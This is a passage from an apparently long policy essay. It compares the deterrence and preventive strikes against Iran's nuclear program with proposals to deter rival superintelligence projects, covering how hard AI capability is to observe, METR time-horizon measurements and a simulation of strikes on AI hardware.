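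Iran's secret preparations expanded as an attack became more likely, which is the opposite of what a deterrent threat is meant to achieve. In public, its officials talked less about building a bomb, and its diplomats sought new negotiations. Threats seem to have moderated Iran's public behavior while giving it a stronger reason to prepare in secret.

There is also good evidence that threats helped keep Iran from building a bomb. Iran halted its organized weapons program in 2003, the year the United States invaded Iraq, and Brewer attributes the halt to international pressure and the risk of attack. He also thinks Iranian leaders doubted they could complete a rush to a bomb because the United States and Israel could detect and disrupt it. By 2023 Iran could have made the uranium for a bomb in weeks, but building a device would have taken months more, during which its enemies could have bombed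 it. This kind of deterrent depends on how well Iran thinks foreign intelligence agencies can monitor its program, and it doesn't require an announced limit on its uranium stockpile.

Brewer served on the US National Security Council and drew on conversations with American, European and Middle Eastern officials. He had no records of decisions made in Tehran and acknowledges that Iranian perceptions are difficult to judge from open sources. The most useful indirect evidence is that Iran spent four years enriching to 60 percent without going higher. Going from 60 to 90 percent would have taken little further enrichment work and would have alarmed other governments more than anything Iran had yet done, so a government that only wanted to put pressure on others had reason to do it. Iran probably feared the response, but the response it feared may have been the return of UN sanctions, which Britain,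 France and Germany could still impose.

### Sanctions, doctrine and domestic choice

An article in War on the Rocks suggests that Iran amassed highly enriched uranium mainly to gain leverage in negotiations with the United States. That motive explains much of the timing. Iran exceeded the limits of the 2015 agreement after it lost sanctions relief, and in 2025 it faced the return of UN sanctions unless it reached a new deal. The motive also explains why Iran would stop short of building a bomb. It could dilute uranium or ship it abroad in exchange for concessions, but a finished weapon would be much harder to trade and would probably end the talks. The motive explains the 2024 weapons research less well, because Iran could hardly bargain with work it was trying to hide.

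Iranian officials attributed the country's restraint to Khamenei's religious decree against nuclear weapons. The decree may have mattered, but by 2024 members of the elite were treating it as something they could change if Iran was threatened, so threats risked weakening it. Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to Khamenei, said in May 2024 that Iran would have no choice but to revise its military doctrine if its existence were in danger. In October, 39 of the 290 members of parliament called for a revision. Brewer notes that some moderate conservatives and even reformists had expressed sympathy for the idea.

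Hedging can also be a compromise between people who want a bomb and people who do not. Vipin Narang, whose study of proliferation strategies Brewer uses, finds that it often reflects domestic disagreement. In January 2025, American intelligence agencies judged that pressure was building on Khamenei to restart the weapons program. He had not restarted it when Israel attacked that June. If his caution was one of the main restraints on the program, the attack that killed him in February 2026 removed that restraint.

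These explanations overlap with deterrence. Some Iranians presumably opposed a bomb because they expected it to bring an attack, so a lack of domestic agreement could be partly an effect of threats. Still, except in the spring of 2013, bargaining over sanctions explains the rises and pauses in enrichment better than the threats do. The threats are more convincing as a reason why Iran never tried to finish a weapon.

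### The failure of Iran's latent deterrence

According to Fuhrmann, latent deterrence works best when a state can make the explosive material, has a lot at stake and is not unmistakably building a weapon. Brewer judges that Iran met all three conditions between 2023 and 2025, so the result counts against the theory.

For a while Iran's strategy seemed to work. Iran also relied on its missiles and on allied armed groups, which attacked American forces more than 170 times between October 2023 and early February 2024. The United States was slow to retaliate. It also discouraged a formal censure of Iran at the IAEA in November 2023 and March 2024, partly because it feared that Iran would expand its nuclear program. In January 2024 the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, Mohammad Eslami, said on television that Iran had already achieved deterrence without breaking any rules.

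In April, after Israel bombed an Iranian consulate in Syria, Iran fired more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel. While Iran waited for Israel's response, the officer in charge of guarding its nuclear sites warned that an attack on them could lead Iran to reconsider its nuclear doctrine. Israel destroyed air-defense equipment protecting one of the sites but did not attack the site itself. Brewer thinks Iranian officials may have concluded that the warning had worked. Yet when they expected another Israeli attack in October, and had more reason to fear for the nuclear sites, they made very few such threats. He infers that they had come to believe the threats were likely to provoke an attack.

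Israel spared the enrichment plants again that October. Brewer credits this more to the Biden administration, which had urged Israel to avoid nuclear and oil sites, than to latent deterrence. Israel attacked the plants the following June, when the United States, under a different president, no longer opposed such an attack.

Iran's threat to build a bomb if attacked had a basic weakness, because an attack would hit the plants and people Iran needed to build one. Israel also had good intelligence and could expect to detect a rush to build a bomb in time to strike again. It had less to fear from conventional retaliation in the meantime because Hezbollah was badly weakened and Iran's air defenses were damaged. RUSI's *Will Iran Get the Bomb?* (2025) adds that rebuilding the program would not by itself give Iran a nuclear deterrent.

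The NUS Middle East Institute's *The Fallout from the Failure of Israeli and Iranian Deterrence* concludes that deterrence failed on both sides. Iran's retaliation did not prevent the next attack on its territory or save its supreme leader. Israel was stronger and had repeatedly shown that it would use force, but it could not prevent Iranian missile attacks either.

### An illustration of what assurance is worth

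A small model can illustrate how much a threat depends on assurance. Suppose Iran's leaders must either advance the nuclear program or hold back. Advancing gains them *B* if nobody disrupts the program and loses them *L* if somebody does. Holding back gains them nothing, but there is a probability *r* that an enemy attacks anyway and they lose *L*. If *p* is the chance of disruption when they advance, they can expect:

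- from advancing, (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*
- from holding back, −*rL*

The threat deters them when advancing is worth less than holding back. Rearranging gives:

*p* > (*B* + *rL*) / (*B* + *L*)

Let *B* be 2 and *L* be 8. If restraint guarantees safety, *r* is 0 and the chance of disruption has to exceed 0.2. If Iran expects an attack one time in four even when it holds back, *r* is 0.25 and the chance has to exceed 0.4.

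Now suppose that outsiders have a 0.9 chance of detecting an advance, a 0.3 chance of acting if they detect it and a 0.8 chance of success if they act. Multiplying these gives a 0.216 chance of disruption. The threat deters Iran when restraint is safe but fails once *r* exceeds 0.02. To offset an *r* of 0.25 through resolve alone, the threatening state would have to raise its chance of acting from 0.3 to about 0.56.

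Rewarding restraint also lowers the chance of disruption needed to deter Iran. If holding back brought sanctions relief worth 2, the required chance would fall from 0.4 back to 0.2. The interim agreement of 2013 offered Iran a modest reward of this kind.

None of these numbers is an estimate. The model treats a long series of small steps as one choice, assumes that a failed attack costs Iran nothing, and makes an attack equally damaging whether or not Iran has advanced. It also assumes that leaders know the odds and decide by comparing averages. Perhaps most importantly, it leaves out the possibility that *B* depends on *r*. A government that expects attacks whatever it does will value a bomb more highly, as protection. If *B* rises from 2 to 4 while *r* is 0.25, the chance of disruption has to exceed 0.5.

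The model does show why carrying out a threat can both strengthen and weaken the next one. The bombing of June 2025 should have raised Iran's estimate of *p*, but it probably raised *r* as well because it came during negotiations. The second war must have raised *r* further. In 2026 Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favors a more restrained foreign policy, argued that Iran now sees the attacks as a threat to the state as well as to its government, and will probably resist harder to restore deterrence.

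### Osirak and earlier attacks on nuclear programs

Israel had bombed a nuclear program before, in June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. Supporters long credited the raid with keeping a bomb from Saddam Hussein. In *Revisiting Osirak*, the Norwegian scholar Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer drew on several new Iraqi sources and found that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also triggered a secret weapons program where none had existed. She concluded that ten years later, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

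The reactor itself was less dangerous than Israel believed. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, an October 2011 policy brief from the Belfer Center, Braut-Hegghammer says that Iraq wanted to learn skills there that would help if it later acquired a more suitable, uninspected reactor, and did not intend to use this one to make plutonium for weapons.

RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012) quotes the political scientist Dan Reiter's figures for the growth of Iraq's nuclear program after the Osirak raid, from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* gives a smaller, tenfold increase in people and money. It uses the raid to illustrate what Scott Silverstone calls the preventive war paradox, in which a military success leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

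Spending is better evidence of Saddam's determination than of his progress, and other things, such as Iraq's long war with Iran, may have strengthened that determination. Nobody can know whether he would have started a weapons program later without the raid, perhaps with a working reactor and better-trained scientists. The program's outcome is also uncertain because the 1991 Gulf War interrupted it. Those who want to bomb again can cite that interruption in support of repeated strikes, while critics can reply that the first strike made another war more necessary.

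Braut-Hegghammer doubts that attacks affect every nuclear program the same way. She suggests that a state with very little nuclear infrastructure may find rebuilding too expensive and give up, while a state that can already make bomb material may speed up its pursuit of a weapon. A state partway to making its own nuclear fuel could respond either way. She put Iran among the states that can already make bomb material and saw a particular danger there, because its elite seemed not to have agreed on building a bomb and an attack might settle the argument in favor of building one.

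The evidence since June 2025 does not clearly confirm this. After the strikes, more of Iran's elite came to see stopping short of a bomb as a mistake, as she expected, but nobody has produced evidence of a decision to build one. That does not settle the question, because Iraq took ten years to reach the threshold and inspectors cannot see what Iran is doing with its remaining uranium. The evidence better supports her warning that attacks push programs underground.

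Osirak is only one case, and there are few others for larger comparisons. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, calls attacks on nuclear facilities relatively rare. Braut-Hegghammer's brief counted only three clear cases up to 2011 of attacks aimed specifically at nuclear infrastructure: Osirak, Allied sabotage of a heavy water plant in occupied Norway in 1942 and 1943, and Israel's bombing of a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007.

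Because few attacks on nuclear programs have taken place, Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* also counts attacks that governments seriously considered but did not carry out between 1941 and 2000. It found that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did little to stop attackers. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. If this holds for Iran, its general hostility to Israel made an attack more likely at any level of enrichment. Part of *r* in the model would then have come from Israel's view of Iran's government, and Iran could not have removed that part by reducing its uranium stock.

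Researchers can count only the plans that governments recorded and later disclosed, and an average over sixty years is little help in predicting when a particular attack will come. Israel waited until Hezbollah and Iran's air defenses were much weaker, which suggests that expected retaliation matters more than the general finding implies.

The same two scholars also asked whether attacks delay nuclear programs, comparing 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks caused modest delays. Wartime attacks were less effective because the attackers often missed their targets or did not know where the important ones were. The attacks that worked came well before the target was close to a bomb, when an attack is hardest to justify legally. Sixteen cases are too few for a precise estimate, and any estimate of the delay depends on a guess about how fast the program would otherwise have moved.

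Iran in 2025 differed from those earlier successes because it had spread out its plants, buried some of them and learned to build its own centrifuges. The attacks still damaged its enrichment plants more than the wartime record would have suggested. The uranium enriched to 60 percent did fit the wartime pattern, since the attacks probably missed most of it.

### Preventive war without proof

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, ask why states start preventive wars when both sides could avoid the losses of fighting. In their mathematical model, one state can invest in military power, for example through a weapons program, and a rival can attack before the investment yields that power. If the rival can see the investment perfectly, the first state does not invest, because it knows it would be attacked before it gained anything. The rival then has no reason to strike.

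When a state can hide its investment in a weapon, it is tempted to present its rival with a finished one. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence, so it can end up fighting a state that was not building a weapon. Debs and Monteiro apply this argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. David Lake, who had proposed a different explanation for that war, wrote on the politics blog Duck of Minerva that the model's main innovation was the delay between investment and military benefit, because it gives the rival time to attack.

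Much of this fits June 2025, when Israel attacked partly over weapons research that outsiders could see far less clearly than declared uranium. The model implies that monitoring, besides catching violations, lets a state that is holding back prove it, which lowers the chance that an enemy attacks by mistake. Iran gave up some of that protection when it cut inspectors' access in 2021, and much more after the strikes of 2025.

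However, uncertainty may not be the main cause. The political scientist William Spaniel argued that imperfect information cannot explain the 2003 Iraq war, because Saddam took credible steps to reopen negotiations just before the fighting began. The same objection applies to Iran, which offered broad IAEA monitoring two days before the attack of February 2026. A government that mainly wanted to know what Iran was doing had good reason to wait for the technical talks already scheduled. Inspections also could not have achieved the war's other aims, such as destroying Iran's missiles and navy.

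## Observing enrichment and observing AI capability

Critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) have objected that it lacks features that made nuclear deterrence work, such as reliable retaliation. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), published three months after the first attacks on Iran, replied that this was the wrong standard. MAIM threatens to disrupt a dangerous project before it succeeds, rather than to respond to an attack as nuclear deterrence does. The paper called this approach "analogous to the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts."

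The comparison is right about the type of threat, since in both cases a state threatens to damage the program itself before it yields a weapon. The attacks were preventive, though, rather than preemptive. Eisenstadt (2025) used the more accurate term the following week in *The Risk and Reward of Preventive Strikes Against Iran*. He called the strikes "a major gamble" and thought the extent of the damage was still unclear.

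Hendrycks and Khoja don't discuss how the earlier threats had fared. By September 2025 Iran had passed Netanyahu's 2012 red line and many of the limits in the 2015 agreement, so their example is a threat that failed to stop enrichment and that two governments then carried out. They would accept partial success, arguing that threats could steer even a state determined to build superintelligence toward less risky methods and make it spend money on protection. Iran did spend money on burying its plants to protect them, but this gave Israel a reason to attack sooner.

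They also leave out the IAEA's inspectors. Before June 2025, the agency's quarterly reports gave Iran's declared stock of 60 percent enriched uranium to within a few kilograms, and nobody has a comparable figure for a rival's AI capability.

### What outsiders can measure

The table compares what outsiders could observe in Iran before June 2025 with what they can observe in a foreign AI program.

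| | Uranium enrichment | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physical quantity | Kilograms of uranium and the share of U-235 | Chips, electric power and buildings; no agreed unit for capability |
| Known danger point | About 25 kg of U-235 in weapons-grade uranium for one bomb | None agreed; MAIM's authors suggest intelligence recursion |
| Distance from permitted use to danger | About a year under the 2015 limits, later days or weeks, plus the time to build a bomb | Disputed, from days to years |
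| Declared sites | Natanz, Fordow and others | No duty to declare sites to a rival |
| Outside inspection | The IAEA, almost daily | No international inspectorate; outside evaluators depend on what companies show them |
| Hidden steps | Weaponization and possible secret plants | New algorithms, unreleased models and automated research inside companies |

A bomb needs a certain mass of U-235, so anyone who knows the weight and enrichment level of Iran's stock can calculate roughly how many bombs it might yield. Netanyahu and Yadlin disagreed in 2013 about whether to count oxide powder, but they were arguing about the same kilograms of uranium. Two governments in a dispute about AI capability would first have to agree on what to measure.

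Inspectors can also examine nuclear sites without learning much about anything else. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe make this point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues from RAND, an American research organization. They describe nuclear technology as a narrow niche with its own facilities, so a visit to a power plant reveals little about a country's conventional forces. AI is used in both civilian business and military systems, and the two uses can look identical. Inspectors verifying a limit on AI would probably need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models. Vaynman and Volpe therefore place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control and consider proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed.

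This contrast is slightly overstated. Iran began to treat even the location of its uranium as a military secret after its enemies bombed the sites that held it. A state that expects sabotage will have the same reason to hide its chips, even if inspectors don't ask about its algorithms.

Vaynman and Volpe instead propose that leading states and companies agree on ways to mark military AI as military, such as separate hardware or safety protocols. They cite long-range missiles as a precedent. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed these missiles in much the same way as space rockets. By the 1970s, they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos, and outsiders could tell them apart from space rockets. Similar marks might help outsiders identify AI in weapons, but they would not reveal an intelligence recursion, which a civilian company could carry out in a commercial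 datacenter.

### Computing power and capability

Much of the AI hardware is easy to see. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the most advanced AI requires billions of dollars' worth of equipment, in datacenters so large and hot that their owners cannot easily put them underground. Watching these datacenters is a bit like counting centrifuges, in that it gives an idea of what a program could do but not of what it is doing.

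In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold bases his objection on this gap. He finds that the MAIM proposal focuses mostly on computing power, chips and datacenters. He thinks new algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data could matter as much, and a company can develop any of them without constructing a new building. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed with much less money and infrastructure than leading American models required. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

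Iran's enrichment also depended on more than the number of centrifuges. After the Stuxnet attack, output at Natanz rose while many cascades stood idle, and outsiders could tell because inspectors tracked the uranium produced. Outsiders cannot see how efficient an AI company's algorithms are, and they may not see its best model either, since the company can use a model internally before releasing it.

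Arnold worries about both false alarms and missed threats. The United States might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was racing toward superintelligence, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. American spies might also miss a powerful new model design, and China would then reach superintelligence unopposed.

Some invented numbers show how common false alarms could be. Suppose a government examines 1,000 suspicious projects, and a recursion is under way in 50 of them. Its analysts recognize 40 of the 50 (80 percent) but also raise the alarm about 95 of the other 950 (10 percent). About seven alarms in ten would then be false. To make nine in ten correct, the analysts would have to cut their false alarm rate from 10 percent to about half of 1 percent. When inspectors had doubts about a sample from Fordow, they could take another one. A government deciding whether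 to attack over a suspected recursion might have no way to repeat the test.

The number of companies makes AI capability harder to observe. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs developing the most advanced models, with more in Europe. He thinks spying is easier for China, because security at American labs is lax and the Chinese state can watch its own companies and citizens closely. But Chinese firms increasingly publish their models, which helps the United States somewhat.

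Spying on AI can also look like theft. Knowing the weight of Iran's uranium stock doesn't help anyone else enrich uranium, but a spy who learns how a rival's algorithm works can copy it. The rival will therefore try to keep out even spies who only want to measure its progress, and Arnold expects it to spread false information to make that progress look slower.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but reply that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, with or without MAIM. This is a fair defense of their proposals for verification and talks, but a weaker defense of their red line, because a government that cannot tell whether a rival has crossed a line cannot base its response on that.

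### Recognizing the threshold

Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, doubts that governments would know when a rival had reached the decisive point. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, he recalls how the United States detected a secret Soviet nuclear test in Kazakhstan. Over the following days and weeks, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. Even then, some senior officials did not believe the American monopoly was over until they saw further intelligence. Rehman expects no equivalent of those filters for superintelligence, and he thinks people may accept only gradually that it exists.

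The Soviet case was also easier than the one MAIM presents. The filters detected the Soviet bomb only after it had been built, too late to prevent it. Under MAIM, rivals would have to recognize progress toward superintelligence well before anyone achieved it. The 2025 dispute over whether Iran had begun weaponization is a closer parallel. Israel shared some of its intelligence with the United States, but the two governments still reached different conclusions.

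There may be no single moment to detect. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that superintelligence has no discrete threshold. If the United States reached it a week before China, it would not automatically dominate, and China would probably be safe as long as its own AI remained nearly as good. A red line set at some level of capability would then miss the danger, which would come from the gap between the two countries. A government would need to know its own position as well as its rival's, and the dangerous level would shift whenever either side advanced. Barak's zone of immunity had the same problem because it depended on Israel's bombs as much as on Iran's tunnels.

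*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, whose author also co-wrote an earlier RAND critique of MAIM, applies this to the decision to go to war. The author doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify an attack, partly because there is "no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack."

### Small steps and coerced transparency

Hendrycks and Khoja draw their line at full autonomy, so today's research, in which AI assists people, doesn't cross it. In his essay for MIRI, David Abecassis objects that this is nearly the latest point at which a rival could react. He calls the "breakout" distance, a term borrowed from nuclear policy, extremely short, because a company whose AI systems write software on their own, which is acceptable, may need to do little more to turn them into a decisive weapon.

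A company could also reach recursion by salami tactics without intending to. Abecassis expects the help that AI gives to AI researchers to grow smoothly, so there may be no step that clearly crosses the line. Training a model to be better at programming will probably make it better at AI research too. Developers often cannot predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, and they can improve a finished model considerably through further training or better software tools. Uranium enriched to 3.67 percent, by contrast, stays at 3.67 percent until somebody puts it back into a centrifuge.

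"Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because the threat needs a red line that the threatening state can monitor, which it cannot do without the inspections. To get around this, the state would have to threaten targets it can already see, such as harmless AI projects or targets unrelated to AI. He thinks that this would be unprecedented and that other states would resist it as blackmail.

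The Iranian record supports Abecassis. Other governments got Iran to accept the 2015 inspections by restricting its oil exports and banking and then offering relief. They could do both without knowing exactly what was happening inside the plants. When the United States and Israel bombed the plants, inspectors lost nearly all their access, and Iran has since made their full return conditional on an end to the threats. Iran had also accepted basic inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty long before the crisis, but no such treaty covers AI.

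Hendrycks and Khoja still see deterrence as the most realistic route to inspections, since states will not accept them without a strong reason. They mention verifying where chips are and using AI to help inspect datacenters. Some AI companies may want verification for other reasons. In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or pause frontier development, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. It argued that a pause by one company alone would only change who was in the lead. Such a mechanism would also need inspections, but states would have agreed to them without being threatened.

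Abecassis would draw red lines much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in datacenters. Outsiders could monitor these more easily, much as they could count declared centrifuges more easily than find a weapons workshop. He accepts that this would delay some benefits of AI, because the aim is to prevent advanced AI from being developed at all. An early line would also share the main drawback of a line at enrichment, which is that a country could cross it for ordinary commercial reasons. A rival would then have to decide whether to attack datacenters that might pose no danger.

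### The case for ambiguous lines

Hendrycks and Khoja respond to the objection that a recursion would be too fast for rivals to act. They reply that most projections give it months to years to produce superintelligence, which would be plenty of time. If it is faster than that, they suggest using the transparency measures to support earlier red lines with wider margins.

A few months might not be enough time. Heinonen estimated that inspectors would have needed at least three months to confirm hidden enrichment at a declared Iranian site. If spies took that long to confirm a recursion that lasted six months, half of it would be over before any government began to debate its response.

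Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence does not require precise lines. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not specified how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws that use words like "reasonable" also constrain people effectively. But Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threat tied to "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work) would be too vague to work.

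Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, gives a further argument for some vagueness. An explicit line may be more credible, but it shows an opponent how close it can safely come. Obama's advisers raised the same objection in 2012. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, argues by contrast that the main source of instability is a long period in which states cannot judge each other's progress, and that a faster and more open race might be safer.

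The power grid is a weak analogy for AI. If an attack blacked out several states, Americans would know at once that something had happened, and the attacker would be uncertain about how they would respond. In a dispute over recursion, the two sides might not agree that it had begun. A court can apply a word like "reasonable" because it hears evidence from both parties, but rival governments have no such court.

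American warnings to Iran were also often vague, and they did not keep its stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent from growing. Iran did stop short of 90 percent, for reasons that are disputed, but both sides knew that 90 percent was weapons-grade. A vague threat may work better when the technology has recognizable stopping points. AI capability has few, so rivals would have to agree on some.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to rely heavily on continuing talks to make clear when one of them has crossed a line. Where talks fail, they think early acts of sabotage could make this clear instead. The covert attacks on Iran offer little support for this idea, because the attackers stated no terms.

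### Measuring recursion in 2026

AI's closest equivalent to an enrichment level may be the time horizon, a measure from METR, which tests AI models. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of its tasks, then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures. One such curve gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ), where *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the model's 50 percent time horizon.

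By the spring of 2026, the best models had reached the end of this scale. In May, METR warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR had found Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours. Part of the problem is a shortage of long tasks. METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more.

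Values within the range were uncertain too, partly because METR does not know exactly how long people would take on each task. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30 percent, but it could not rule out no change or a reduction of up to 60 percent. A horizon measured at ten hours might therefore be anywhere from four to ten hours. By contrast, inspectors had directly measured nearly all of Iran's declared stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent before the strikes of June 2025.

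Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software and research. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes. These differences matter less for a red line at recursion, which mainly involves software and research, but an outsider would still have to judge from test tasks how well a model does a company's actual work.

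Anthropic acknowledges that public tests cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. A company could, for example, report the share of its research that AI leads. But if people still supervised the work, even a high share would not be a recursion under Hendrycks and Khoja's definition.

A company's own evidence may not convince outsiders. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's argument about automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The argument relied partly on a survey about use of the model, and METR criticized the sample size, the questions and how Anthropic had framed them. A foreign government would probably see less of such evidence than METR did, and would have more reason to distrust it.

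A rival's estimate also depends on what it measures. In June, Anthropic said that Claude was writing 80 percent of its code. A rival that tracked this share might have thought a recursion was close, while one that tracked how much of the research was still directed by people might have thought it was some way off.

Neither measure translates directly into research speed. If AI did a share *s* of the research instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go 1 / (1 − *s*) times as fast, according to Amdahl's law. That would be twice as fast at 50 percent, ten times at 90 percent and a hundred times at 99 percent. The Next Web reports this effect at Anthropic, where human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more code.

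The formula leaves out AI's help to the people still doing research and the time experiments take. Still, it offers some support for a line at full autonomy, because most of the acceleration comes near the end. That line would be hard to enforce, because an outsider would struggle to tell 90 percent from 99, even though research would go ten times as fast at 99. A government that waited for full autonomy might also wait too long, since METR warned in its review that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

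### When a rival would strike

In an invented example, a company reports that AI led 1 percent of its research in January and 20 percent in July. A rival government that believed the report would still have to decide whether to attack at 20 percent, at 50 or at 90, and the answer would depend on how fast it expected the share to grow. If the share rises by another 19 points every six months, it will reach 39 percent the following January. If instead the ratio of AI-led research to other research multiplies by the same factor again, the share will reach about 86 percent by then. Both forecasts fit the two reported figures, but a government might think it had more than a year under the first and would have only months under the second.

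A figure like this would become less reliable if a rival threatened to act when it reached a certain level. A company that feared sabotage at 50 percent could put a person nominally in charge of more projects, much as Iran kept its gas stock down by turning some of it into powder. Companies can also have reasons to exaggerate. Mueller notes that they have strong incentives to promote the power of AGI because doing so attracts investment.

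A government might not time an attack by a numerical limit. Israel let Iran pass its 2012 limit and attacked years later, when it had a better opportunity. Other factors may matter as much for AI. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out variables that could make preventive war over AGI more or less likely. In his newsletter, *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) summarized RAND's research as finding that the race could make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI.

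Mueller also thinks leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than the actual rate of progress. A leader convinced that recursion leads quickly to superintelligence might strike at 30 percent, while one who doubted it might do nothing at 90. Chinese leaders might not want to strike at all. Mueller suggests they could be content to let American companies reach AGI first, steal what they could of the research, and count on China to use the technology better.

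## Whether attacks could stop an AI program

A government attacking a rival's AI program would need to destroy something the rival could not quickly replace. The June 2025 strikes wrecked Iran's enrichment plants, but they probably missed most of its uranium enriched to 60 percent, and Iran still had many trained people. An attack on datacenters would also destroy buildings and machines, but much of what remained would be easier to save than uranium.

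### What would survive

Training an AI model produces its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. The weights are a computer file, so the developer can keep copies in many places, and if an attacker destroys nine of ten copies, the developer still has the whole model. Iran can't copy its uranium, so destroying nine-tenths of its stock enriched to 60 percent would eliminate about nine of the ten bombs it could make from that stock.

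| What the program needs | Iran after June 2025 | An AI program after an attack on datacenters |
|---|---|---|
| Its product so far | About 441 kg of 60 percent uranium, probably mostly intact | Weights, complete in any surviving copy |
| Equipment | Known plants out of action; an unknown number of stored centrifuges | Chips at other sites, including those that ordinary businesses use |
| Knowledge | Centrifuge designs and nearly two decades of practice | Algorithms and research results, which are easy to copy |
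| People | Israel targeted at least 14 scientists; many others remain | Researchers, who rarely work inside the datacenters |
| Work left to do | About a hundredth of the enrichment work for each bomb | Unknown |

The last row favors the attacker of an AI program. Iran would need only a small plant to finish enriching enough of its uranium for one bomb. Nobody knows how far today's models are from superintelligence, but reaching it probably takes a very large number of chips, so losing equipment could set back an AI developer more than it would set back an Iranian rush for a single bomb. However, a surviving model that is good at AI research could help its owners make progress with fewer chips.

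*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that some advances in AI do not depend on large clusters of chips in particular places, so it is hard to see how sabotage would stop them. It concludes that deterrence might hold back the most advanced systems for a while but would slow AI progress, not permanently halt it. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that the supply chains for the best AI chips are fragile enough for a powerful state to block them for "months or years." Such a blockage would also be a delay, but how long it lasted would matter a great deal.

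### A simulation of the delay

One quantitative model simulates conventional strikes on American and Chinese AI hardware. It starts with the effective compute that a developer would need to train a superintelligent model or a less capable one. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms, so halving the operations an algorithm needs counts the same as doubling the number of chips.

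The simulation then forecasts how much hardware each country will have. It puts China's share of the world's AI computing power at about 14 percent now and 9 percent by the time of an attack, assuming the United States will have partly cut off imports, smuggling and remote access. It also forecasts how quickly algorithms improve as researchers get more hardware. Finally, it removes the hardware that an attack destroys and measures how much later the country reaches the target.

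| What the attack destroys | Effect in the simulation |
|---|---|
| 50 to 90 percent of existing computing power | Little delay, because new hardware soon makes up the loss |
| Chip production only | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early |
| Both | A similar peak, and the attack stays useful until later in AI development |
| Both, followed by 90 percent of new hardware every month | A much longer delay |

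Overall, the attacks delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years. No attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by more than three years.

These results create a timing problem. Attacking chip production works best while AI is immature, but that is also when a government has the least evidence that a rival's program is dangerous. By the time the evidence is strong, the rival has already installed most of the chips it needs. Fuhrmann and Kreps found the same problem with attacks on nuclear programs.

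The country under attack can also pool its surviving hardware. In the simulation, its government gives the leading company nine-tenths of what is left and of everything built later. The company stops serving customers and uses all of it for AI research. This nearly cancels the effect of attacking both datacenters and chip production. After a milder attack on chip production alone, the leading company could end up with more computing power than it would have had without an attack.

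Invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose the leading company has 20 percent of its country's computing power and uses 60 percent of that for research, or 12 percent of the national total. An attack then destroys 90 percent of the country's hardware. If the company gets nine-tenths of what remains and uses it all for research, it has 9 percent of the old total, or three-quarters of its earlier research capacity. If the attack had destroyed only 80 percent, the company would have 18 percent, or one and a half times its earlier research capacity. The attacker has to destroy about 87 percent of the hardware before the company loses any research capacity.

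Pooling would work less well if the surviving chips were scattered or of different kinds, since training a large model requires many chips to work closely together. Pooling would also take hardware away from businesses, hospitals and the armed forces during a crisis. Still, a government whose territory had just been attacked would probably accept those losses.

### What the estimate depends on

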